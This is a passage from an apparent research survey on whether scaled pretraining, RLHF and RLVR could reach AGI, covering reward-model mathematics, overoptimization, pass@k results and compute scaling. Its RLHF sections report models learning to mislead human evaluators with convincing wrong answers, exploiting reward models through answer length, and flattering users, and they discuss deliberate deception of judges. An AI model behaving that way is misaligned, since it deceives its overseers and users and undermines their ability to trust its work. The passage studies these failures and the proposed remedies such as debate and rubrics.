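| No world model (LeCun) | Strict and broad | A larger language model plans reliably in unfamiliar physical settings | A smaller system of another design plans much better |
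| Ceiling of human judgement (Silver and Sutton) | Strict only | A model trained only on human ratings makes discoveries its judges could not have recognised | Such models stop improving while models trained on outcomes continue |
| Weak generalization (Sutskever) | Strict and broad | A model learns a new trade from about as much practice as a person | Every new field needs its own huge set of exercises |
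| Little information per attempt (Karpathy) | Strict and broad, as a matter of cost | Training on month-long projects pays off | Gains dry up as tasks get longer |
| Unreliable reasoning (Marcus) | Strict and broad, unless tools count | Errors on easy, reworded problems become as rare as a competent person's | Those errors persist while scores on hard problems rise |
| No continual learning (Hassabis and Patel) | Strict and broad | Frozen models with notes improve over months on the job | Only a new learning method achieves this |

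Hassabis's Einstein test is more demanding. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) gives the cut-off as 1901 rather than 1911, and the system must work out what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. Success would be very strong evidence that a model can form new scientific concepts, but failure would be harder to interpret because far less text survives from before 1901 than modern models train on. Genewein and colleagues avoid that problem by imagining a model trained on as much text as today's models but with only pre-Newtonian science. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reach general relativity, but nobody can run the experiment because the text does not exist.

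### Extending the recipe or replacing it

In April 2025, according to The Decoder, DeepMind researchers saw no "fundamental blockers" that would limit AI to human level under the current paradigm, "broadly interpreted". In June 2026, Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind called the present recipe insufficient. This is compatible with the earlier statement because they also say that today's methods may evolve fairly smoothly into AGI as developers add components. They count continual learning and better memory as extensions of the current paradigm, and a completely new architecture as a replacement.

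The paper does not confidently predict which of these will be needed. According to 一色 (2026), in *Google DeepMindが描く「AGIの次」 超知能に至る4つの経路と6つのボトルネック*, it concludes with low confidence that AI will probably either stall before AGI or pass fairly smoothly beyond it.

Genewein returned to the subject in an essay that IT之家's *成本狂降至 100 万分之一* dates to 19 November 2026. It describes four routes from AGI to superintelligence: more scaling, new paradigms, large groups of cooperating agents and recursive self-improvement. All four start from AGI, so the essay does not argue that current methods will reach it. A Russian account, *Что будет после AGI*, reports his view that scaling alone does not guarantee all the necessary abilities. It adds that scientists still disagree about whether better versions of existing architectures can fix the weaknesses of current models. Genewein also argues that restricting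 one route, for example by limiting computing power for training, would not necessarily stop progress, because developers could use the others.

During 2026, Hassabis moved his predicted date for AGI earlier, but his list of missing abilities changed much less. In January he told Kantrowitz that AGI would probably need one or two more big breakthroughs, in areas such as continual learning, memory and long-term planning. In October, according to 程, he still required AGI to have the full range of human cognition and original thought. He may expect the breakthroughs to come sooner, or he may now think smaller improvements would be enough.

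The two sides could still disagree about whether scaled deep learning was enough after AGI arrives. A company might, for example, reach it in 2029 with a large pretrained network, reinforcement learning and a new method for updating the weights during use. Amodei could call the method another improvement to deep learning, and Sutskever could call it the research breakthrough he had been waiting for. They could avoid that dispute only by agreeing beforehand which changes would count as a breakthrough.

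## Experiments on reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make a model much more useful with a small fraction of the computing power used for pretraining. In most experiments, however, the gains shrink as developers scale RLHF up, and training a model too heavily on an imperfect reward makes its answers worse. RLHF also requires people to tell good answers from bad ones, which is difficult on hard tasks. These results are evidence against the strict claim that scaled pretraining and RLHF are enough to reach AGI, and stronger evidence against the alignment claim that scaled RLHF would make such a system reliably do what its developers intend.

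### The mathematics of RLHF

The reward model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers, gives each answer a score r. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73% and a two-point lead gives 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change these percentages. Chess ratings work in much the same way.

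The developer trains the reward model by adjusting its weights to lower the average of −log P(preferred answer wins) over all comparisons. The loss for a comparison is 0.31 if the model gave the preferred answer a 73% chance and 1.31 if it gave that answer a 27% chance, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly.

The developer then trains the language model to raise the average of

r(x, y) − λ · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

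where x is the request and y the answer. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave to it. The first term favours answers with high scores. The second term takes points away from answers that have become much more likely than they were at the start, and λ sets how many. The average of the logarithm over the model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has drifted. Developers include this penalty because the reward model learned from answers typical of earlier models, and its scores become less reliable as the answers change.

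If training worked perfectly, each answer's final probability would be proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r/λ). Suppose the starting model gives a correct proof in 1% of attempts and a flawed one in the rest, and the correct proof scores two points higher. With λ = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the correct proof by e⁴, or about 55, which raises its probability from 1% to 36%. With a much smaller λ, the model would almost always give the correct proof.

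If the starting model would find a proof only once in a trillion attempts, it would probably never find it during training. In this idealised picture, RLHF makes a model's rare good answers common, but the ability to produce them comes from pretraining. Real networks can do somewhat better, because training on one kind of request may improve their answers to others.

### From backflips to InstructGPT

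Christiano and colleagues, including Leike, Legg and Amodei, showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that the method could work with modern neural networks. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or a video game and chose the clip they preferred. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robotics tasks that already had a known reward. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips without a formula for a good backflip or a human demonstration, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

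The researchers had to keep collecting comparisons as the agent improved. When they used only comparisons from the start of training, an agent playing the tennis-like game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, because the reward model had captured only part of good play. This led to extremely long rallies.

Five years later, OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how about 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's own answers, four to nine at a time. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. People then preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days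 of computing, about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

### What a preference result measures

The small InstructGPT model almost certainly didn't know more than GPT-3, which was over a hundred times its size, but it was better at doing what people asked. In one example, a prompt in French asked for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced more writing prompts, while the largest InstructGPT model wrote the story. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the requests in the dataset, and classification and question answering only about 18%, so following instructions mattered more than specialist knowledge.

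GPT-3 could already do part of what people liked about InstructGPT. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when the researchers put a few examples of good behaviour in GPT-3's prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula converts these percentages into leads of 1.73 and 0.90 points, so a better prompt closed almost half the gap without any training.

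RLHF also lowered scores on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues reversed much of this loss by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. Accuracy improved on some measures. In tasks such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT's outputs contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But when someone asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT's answer gave several theories before stating that there was no hard evidence for them.

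A preference test therefore measures how much people like a model's answers to typical requests, not the hardest task the model can do, which is what matters for AGI. A model could win the test by a wide margin while its ability to prove theorems stayed the same or got worse.

### Overoptimization

The reward model's score is only an estimate of what people want, so raising it too far can make the answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion weights, the "gold" model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller reward models. They then optimized answers for a smaller model's score and checked them with the gold model.

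The simplest way to optimize is best-of-n selection. The language model writes n answers, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This gives a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n from the starting model. If d is the square root of the divergence, the true reward (here, the gold model's score) follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α is how quickly selection improves the answers at first, and β is how quickly errors in the reward model cancel that improvement. The table uses the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

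| d | KL divergence | Answers to choose from | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | About 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | About 147 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | About 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | About 24 million | 0 |

The true reward peaks at d = 2 and falls back to zero at d = 4, where choosing the top-scoring answer out of 24 million would be no better than taking the first one. The smaller reward model's score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that score would see nothing wrong. The researchers chose the formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

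For reinforcement learning, the formula is different:

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Reinforcement learning has separate values of α and β from best-of-n. The true reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance, compared with exactly twice the peak distance in best-of-n. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the reward peaks at about d = 2.7 and returns to zero at about d = 7.4. Reinforcement learning also moves a model much further for the same improvement, so the same value of d doesn't represent the same amount of optimization in both methods.

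Random errors in the reward model explain why the true reward rises more slowly than the score. If the errors vary as much as true quality does, an answer that scores two points above average will typically be only one point better. But such errors can't make the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues think it falls mainly because optimization produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers after the extra length has stopped helping.

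Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the true reward, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. The KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the true reward at any given divergence, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

Collecting new comparisons during training should help more. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal steps, trains a new reward model before each step, and α and β stay the same, the true reward is βd ln k higher than with a single step. In the reinforcement learning example, four steps would give a reward of about 5.1 at d = 7.4, compared with zero for a single step. Assuming constant α and β is optimistic, but the calculation shows why Christiano and colleagues needed new comparisons throughout training.

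Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula used for reinforcement learning also fits these methods well. That study used GPT-4's judgements as the true reward, so neither test shows how much lower people would have rated the answers.

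### Does RLHF improve with scale?

In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), Hou, Du and colleagues trained more than 20 models to find out which parts of RLHF are worth scaling up. With a fixed reward model of 32 billion weights, RLHF improved reasoning scores by an average of 4.4% for a language model with 9 billion weights, but by only 1.9% for one with 200 billion. Gao and colleagues had also found that a larger language model gained less from the same reward model.

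This decline may look worse than it is, because a larger model has fewer mistakes left to correct. Suppose the gains are percentage points, and the smaller model started at 50% accuracy and the larger one at 78%. RLHF would then have corrected just under 9% of each model's errors, making it about equally effective for both.

Other ways of scaling up RLHF also brought limited gains. Increasing the number of answers per request from one to four helped most, while going up to 16 added little and lowered scores on a test of chat quality. When the researchers trained on more than 200,000 requests, the reward kept rising, but results in mathematics and programming levelled off early. A larger reward model was more useful. With four answers per request, raising its size from 9 to 32 billion weights lifted the average score on five benchmarks from 52.3 to 53.5, compared with 50.7 before RLHF, but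 the smaller reward model did better on the chat test.

For mathematics and programming, Hou and colleagues trained the reward model on whether answers were correct, so this wasn't a pure test of human feedback. The strict claim allows only human preferences, and the gains from RLHF with those alone might have been even smaller.

Larger reward models can also be harder to exploit. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models with 7 and 72 billion weights. When trained with the smaller one, the model increased its reward partly by writing longer answers, while answer length was much more stable with the larger one. Training with the larger one also gave about 3% higher accuracy on a mathematics competition, but made almost no difference to programming results.

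More training data doesn't always improve performance. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that performance fell noticeably when the researchers used 20% or 50% of their newly collected prompts instead of 10%, and suggests that good training prompts are scarce.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on what a given number of comparisons can achieve. They assume that the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that the developer chooses all the comparisons in advance. The average gain over the starting model is then at most

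σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. Even with p = 1, the most favourable case, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. That is 500 times as much data for a limit 37% higher. Doubling the limit for 10,000 comparisons would take about 80 quadrillion.

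Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-weight model in place of human judges, and the square root of ln M fitted the results closely. For the smallest reward models, ln M without the square root fitted about as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but both forms grow very slowly. The researchers only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a new one.

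The limit still leaves room for large improvements. If quality follows a bell curve, the starting model would produce an answer five standard deviations above its average only about once in 3.5 million attempts. Better pretraining also raises that average, so the limit doesn't apply to pretraining and RLHF together. It does make it unlikely that developers could reach AGI just by collecting more comparisons for an existing model.

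Developers can also collect comparisons more efficiently. The method in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) updates the reward model and language model as people's choices come in, and selects the comparisons likely to be most informative. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched a standard method that used 200,000. The limit derived by Aouad and colleagues doesn't cover comparisons chosen this way. But if returns grew as slowly here, ten times as much data would raise the limit by only about 10% in this range. Needing a tenth as many comparisons would then make RLHF much cheaper without making the resulting model much more capable.

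### Tasks that people cannot judge well

Most of these studies treat the judge's preferences as correct, whether the judge is a person or a gold model. On hard tasks, people may prefer a wrong answer because they can't see what is wrong with it. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. They say their experiments don't capture this kind of error.

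Suppose a model answers half of a set of hard questions correctly. Evaluators approve all the correct answers and catch 80% of the wrong ones, so they approve 60% of all answers. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing and evaluators catch only half of them, approval rises to 75%, although the model is no more accurate.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports evidence that models trained with a learned reward in question answering and programming came to exploit evaluators' weaknesses and persuade them even when the answers were wrong. The researchers also trained models with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers or programs that passed every test. These models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. In question answering, their explanations were often unconvincing, so evaluators marked themselves as unsure.

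Either approval or accuracy can therefore rise with little or no gain in the other. The experiment covered only two kinds of task, and evaluators with more time or better tools might have caught more errors. But similar problems can occur in released products. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter its users.

Collecting more comparisons reduces the effect of evaluators' random mistakes, but not of mistakes they share. Aouad and colleagues changed about a third of their labels at random, and the true reward still grew in nearly the same way with more data, because random errors tend to cancel out. If most evaluators make the same mistake, a reward model trained on more of their comparisons only reproduces it more accurately. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but this figure doesn't measure whether they were right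 when they agreed.

### Proposed remedies

One remedy is AI feedback, in which a model replaces or helps the human judge. This makes comparisons much cheaper, and the model can review more material than a person would. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested AI judges on creative writing. A language model wrote two stories, an AI judge chose one, and training made similar stories more likely. The researchers then rated the results with a larger model they had trained on Reddit users' votes.

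One study compared judges that reasoned before choosing with judges that answered immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories written by people, but the immediate judges trained better writers in seven of eight comparisons. In one pair of runs, the writer trained by the immediate judge reached a peak rating of 961, while the writer trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. This may be because the writer's stories become less like the ones used to test the judges, so a judge can do well on the test and still make the errors that matter most in training.

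This is weak evidence against reasoning judges in general. The two kinds of judge also differed in their training, and the final rater was a model that answered immediately, which may have favoured judges of the same kind. A small follow-up with a different rater was inconclusive. The study is more useful as a warning that developers can't choose a judge by its test accuracy alone.

Models trained with larger judge models generally wrote better, even when the judge was already larger than the model being trained. This result is encouraging for training small models, but a company training the most capable model has no stronger model to use as a judge.

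Debate is meant for cases where a person can't easily check all of a model's work. Two copies of the model argue for different answers, and the person decides which made the better case. The person doesn't have to check a whole 200-page analysis if one side can point to the paragraph where it goes wrong. This works only if exposing a false claim is easier than defending it, and if persuasive skill helps the side arguing for the true answer more than the other side. If an error is spread across hundreds of small assumptions, a debater may have no single flaw to point to.

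A rubric divides the judgement into specific criteria. For a medical answer, these might include asking about allergies, giving the correct dose and saying when to seek urgent help. This makes judges more likely to check the substance and less likely to be swayed by a confident tone. But the model earns no reward for qualities the rubric leaves out, and training can weaken them to raise the score. Gao and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that a reward that misses relevant features can, under certain conditions, lead to unlimited harm.

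In weak-to-strong training, developers train a strong model on imperfect labels from a less capable supervisor and hope it learns the intended task without copying the supervisor's mistakes. InstructGPT is somewhat encouraging, because a reward model with 6 billion weights successfully guided a language model with 175 billion. However, people could judge most of InstructGPT's answers. Weak-to-strong training would have to work when people can't judge the answers, and a strong model might then learn to predict the supervisor's errors because doing so earns more reward.

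### The strict claim

Most of these experiments scaled up RLHF on a fixed pretrained model, but the strict claim allows developers to improve pretraining too. So small gains from RLHF are compatible with the claim if pretraining keeps adding new abilities for RLHF to bring out. But if Zvi is right that OpenAI's progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 came almost entirely from later stages of training, much of that progress probably depended on automatic checks, which the strict claim excludes.

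The strict claim is most plausible under definitions like the one in OpenAI's charter, because an experienced reviewer can often recognise a good contract or a well-designed spreadsheet. It is much less plausible under Hassabis's definition, because nobody could reliably score a new theory of physics before testing it. The evidence against the strict claim is moderately strong, but it doesn't count against the broad claim. It is also limited, because the largest model in these scaling tests had only 200 billion weights and used methods from 2024.

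### The alignment claim

Developers can limit ordinary overoptimization by stopping training early, collecting new comparisons and using larger reward models. These methods don't correct mistakes that the evaluators share, and a more capable model may be better at finding such mistakes. This problem is likely to grow as models take on work that fewer people can check.

The experiments also don't test the case that worried Cotra most, a model that understands its training and deliberately deceives its judges. Gao and colleagues say their models weren't powerful enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their formulas may not hold for models that are. The models in the 2024 study didn't need to understand their training to mislead evaluators, because rewarding them for approval was enough.

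Researchers could test the alignment claim by training increasingly capable models with RLHF on problems whose answers they know but the evaluators don't. If evaluators accepted a smaller share of the wrong answers as the models became more capable, that would be good evidence for the claim, but the evidence so far is against it.

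## Experiments on reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can raise scores in mathematics and programming far more than the published experiments with human feedback did. Most of the gain in small and medium-sized models comes from reliably solving problems they could already solve occasionally. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR also creates new abilities. There is also little evidence that practice on tasks that can be checked automatically improves performance on tasks that can't. The broad claim that scaled training is enough to reach artificial general intelligence depends on such improvement for most of those tasks.

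### How the training works

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known early example. The researchers gave a pretrained model questions in mathematics, programming and logic that a program could mark. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. A program rewarded it for correct answers and for setting out its reasoning in the required format. The researchers did not show the model any examples of good reasoning first.

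The training algorithm compares each attempt with the others at the same question. If r_i is the reward for attempt i, its group-relative advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and standard deviation cover all 16 attempts. Training makes every token in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so correct attempts get an advantage of 1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, it gets 3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect.

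If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model therefore learns least from the problems just beyond its ability. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem will succeed at least once in 28% of groups of 16. With a chance of 1 in 10,000, this falls to 0.16%. DeepSeek's model went through its questions only 1.6 times, so it would almost never have learned directly from a problem that hard, though practice on easier ones might have helped.

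During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem. Its responses became much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although the reward depended only on the final answer and the format. Current models can do much harder mathematics, but many researchers still use this algorithm or a close variant.

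Some of these habits may have come from pretraining. Guo and colleagues note that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and that some of its web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models.

### Reliability or new ability

A model could make a gain like DeepSeek's by learning to solve new kinds of problem, or by always solving problems it used to solve only sometimes. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, then for that problem

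pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose model A has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test. Model B always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 60% |
| 10 | 18% | 60% |
| 50 | 64% | 60% |
| 256 | 99% | 60% |

Model B is far more useful to someone who needs one good answer, but Model A is better if a program can pick out the correct attempt, as it can for a formal proof. Training that turned A into B would multiply the single-attempt score by 30 but leave the model unable to solve 40% of the problems.

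Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with RLVR did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. With 128 attempts, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems in one mathematics test than its trained version. On AIME, the base model could also solve almost every problem that the trained model could.

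Lucky guesses do not explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest school mathematics questions it got right, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 questions. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions from a stronger one, did raise the model's score at every number of attempts, so pass@k can detect new abilities.

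*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the loss to problems that the base model rarely solves. If the model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 85% of groups of 16 attempts contain no correct answer, so training can settle on a wrong approach before the model happens to find the right one.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) claims to settle the question in favour of reliability, but its evidence is weak. It tested one model on 30 problems, and the reported gain of 2.1 percentage points with one attempt per problem amounts to less than one problem. Yue and colleagues more cautiously left open whether much more RLVR could eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do.

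### Evidence that RLVR can go further

Longer training may help a model learn strategies that its base model lacks. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment, ProRL, which trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks. ProRL reported solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. However, such long runs are hard to keep stable. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), simply extending a run made programming scores drop sharply, and the researchers had to reset parts of the training process to continue.

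*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) gives a reason to doubt some reports of new abilities. Reasoning models have a limit on how many tokens they can write, and an unfinished answer scores zero. A trained model can therefore score higher just because it finishes in time. Yang compared 20 published models with the models they started from and found that, on physics problems, finishing in time explained the whole gain of ProRL's second version at its training limit of about 8,000 tokens.

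When the starting models had enough room to finish their answers, training mostly made them more reliable. It raised the share of problems a model could solve by at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. Yang also rechecked 144 physics problems that apparently only the trained models had solved, and confirmed this for just 3.5% of them. Yang counted a problem as unsolved after only eight failures, which should have made new abilities easier to find. But most of these models had no more than 7 billion weights, so the result may not hold for frontier models.

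An overall loss can also hide some gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that some problems a base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, while a larger number became unsolvable. Some of the apparent gains could be luck, because a model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt still has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

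A second experiment by Chen and colleagues is more convincing. They updated the model only on problems where all eight of its attempts had failed, and gave wrong answers a negative reward so that the model could still learn from them. Its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. They also found that ordinary training did little good after the 5th pass through the training problems. By the 20th pass, average single-attempt accuracy on two harder tests had risen only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 had fallen from 75.2% to 70.6%.

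A few worked solutions can also help. Cai and colleagues identified problems near the limit of what a model could solve, trained it on a stronger model's solutions to about 20 of them, and then used RLVR. After three rounds, this method had raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR had lowered it by 0.5 points. This shows that RLVR can build on new knowledge given to a model, but not that it can find that knowledge alone. The most capable model would have no stronger one to learn from, though human experts could write some of the solutions.

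Greater reliability is also harder to distinguish from new ability on long problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that models can solve previously unsolvable problems by getting better at steps they could already do. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time has about a 1 in 70,000 chance of solving a 50-step problem, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If its success rate on each step rises to 98%, its chance of solving the whole problem rises to 36%.

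RLVR also does more than strengthen the base model's existing preferences. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let a base model write answers, but substituted the trained model's next token wherever the two models' first choices differed. Replacing about 4% of tokens recovered 90.5% of the trained model's gain on AIME problems. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35%. Making the base model favour its own most likely answers gave no consistent gain on AIME.

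The base model could evidently handle most steps of a solution once it had help with a few decisions. Together, the two models also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone, so higher accuracy doesn't have to reduce variety. Running both models at every step takes a lot of computation, and Zhang and colleagues used the method to study the gain, not to offer a practical product.

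*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, concludes that RLVR makes a model more reliable where it already succeeds and may create new behaviour near the limit of its ability. This fits most of the evidence. It also means that Yue and colleagues' result doesn't refute the broad claim, which allows developers to improve pretraining as well. Like RLHF, RLVR could make a model do reliably what pretraining has enabled it to do only rarely. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) supports this view, because its controlled experiments found that the base model strongly affects what reinforcement learning achieves. The broad claim would be harder to defend if pretraining stopped adding abilities.

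### How the gains change with computing power

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how RLVR improves with computing power (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). They found that the results followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the average share of attempts that succeed after C GPU-hours of training, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the number of GPU-hours needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

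With the invented values R₀ = 20%, A = 60%, B = 1 and C_mid = 10,000 GPU-hours, the success rate reaches 40% after 10,000 GPU-hours. The next four doublings of GPU-hours add 6.7, 5.3, 3.6 and 2.1 percentage points. Each doubling takes twice as many additional GPU-hours as the one before and brings a smaller gain.

The researchers fitted the formula to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run on a model with 8 billion weights, and the second half closely followed the curve it predicted. A developer could therefore use a short run to decide whether a longer one is worth running.

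The ceiling applies only to one model, one training method and one set of problems. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Longer answers and larger batches of training problems also raised it. A larger model outperformed the 8-billion-weight model while using a sixth of the computing power for reinforcement learning. The curve measures success on new problems of the same kind as the training problems, so the 61% ceiling doesn't show how close the model is to a limit on other kinds of work.

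### Ord's calculation

Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that reinforcement learning makes poor use of extra computing power. He based this on OpenAI's published charts for o1, in which using about 100 times as much computing power for reinforcement learning raised the model's AIME score from roughly 33% to 66%. Using 100 times as much computing power to answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%. At these rates, a developer would need 10,000 times as much computing power for reinforcement learning to raise the score from 20% to 80%.

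Ord then compared this with pretraining, where each new generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much computing power as the last. Other researchers had estimated that matching such a gain by using more computing power when the model answers would take about 1,000 times as much. Since reinforcement learning needs the square of that increase, Ord estimated that it would need about a million times as much.

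Increasing reinforcement learning was cheap at first because companhad spent so little on it. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total training cost by about 9%. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought the leading companies were close to spending as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining.

He also concluded that most of the gain from reasoning models came from longer answers, which training had taught the models to use well. In one comparison, the answers were about 30 times longer. A company pays for the extra length every time someone uses the model, but it pays for training only once.

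One objection is that better answers can become training data. A company can let a model produce long answers, keep the solutions that pass a check, and train the next model to reach them more quickly. The extra computation for long answers would then be partly temporary. Another objection is that companies usually change the base model, the training method and the test conditions together, so outsiders cannot easily attribute a gain to one of them. Yang's results also show that longer answers don't explain all of the improvement, because models became more reliable even on problems that both versions had room to finish.

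Progress in 2026 counts against Ord's expectation that computing power would yield less progress, but it doesn't show whether his exchange rates were right. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at about 14 points a year, even as developers began to spend at least as much computing power on later training as on pretraining. But OpenAI's pretraining also seems to have improved again, and companies don't publish enough detail to separate the effect of pretraining from that of later training. Better methods could also have made each hour of reinforcement learning more productive.

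The same progress is compatible with Khatri's curve, because companies kept replacing the models and problems that set its ceiling. It is harder to reconcile with the view that RLVR only makes existing abilities reliable, since AI apparently solved a major open problem in mathematics in September 2026. A base model might have found that solution with enough attempts, but nobody outside the company can test this, and parts of the training other than RLVR may explain the result.

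### One bit per attempt

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt, however long the attempt. DeepSeek's model made 512 attempts in each of 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million in all, so its pass-or-fail rewards could supply at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.67 megabytes. The pretraining data contained 14.8 trillion tokens. Even at one bit per token, that would be nearly three million times as much information. The rewards seem unlikely to have taught the model much new knowledge about the world, but they could have taught it which of its existing behaviors to use.

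The reward also applies equally to every token in an attempt, although Zhang and colleagues recovered most of the gain by changing only 4% of the tokens. Training can separate the important decisions from the rest only by comparing many attempts. A developer can get more information by checking parts of the work separately, since ten test results can provide up to ten bits. A developer can also restart an attempt from several points to see where its chance of success changed, but this takes more computing power.

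However, the limit applies only to information from the reward, and a model can learn more than that by using the reward. AlphaZero needed little more than the results of its games, because the rules of Go already determine which moves are good. The limit matters more when a model needs facts it cannot work out, such as how patients will respond to a new drug. It may need a separate, expensive test for each small piece of information.

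### Work without an automatic check

Training on one checkable subject can help with another. The models in Yang's study had trained on competition mathematics, usually with little or no physics. Among the sixteen that started with enough room to finish their answers, greater reliability raised physics scores by an average of about three percentage points, a real but modest improvement. The physics problems still had answers that a program could check.

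DeepSeek's results are more relevant because its researchers also tested general chat. The table gives the scores after each stage of training. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers.

| After this stage | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples | 59.0% | 50.1% | 77.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 55.8% | 73.2% |
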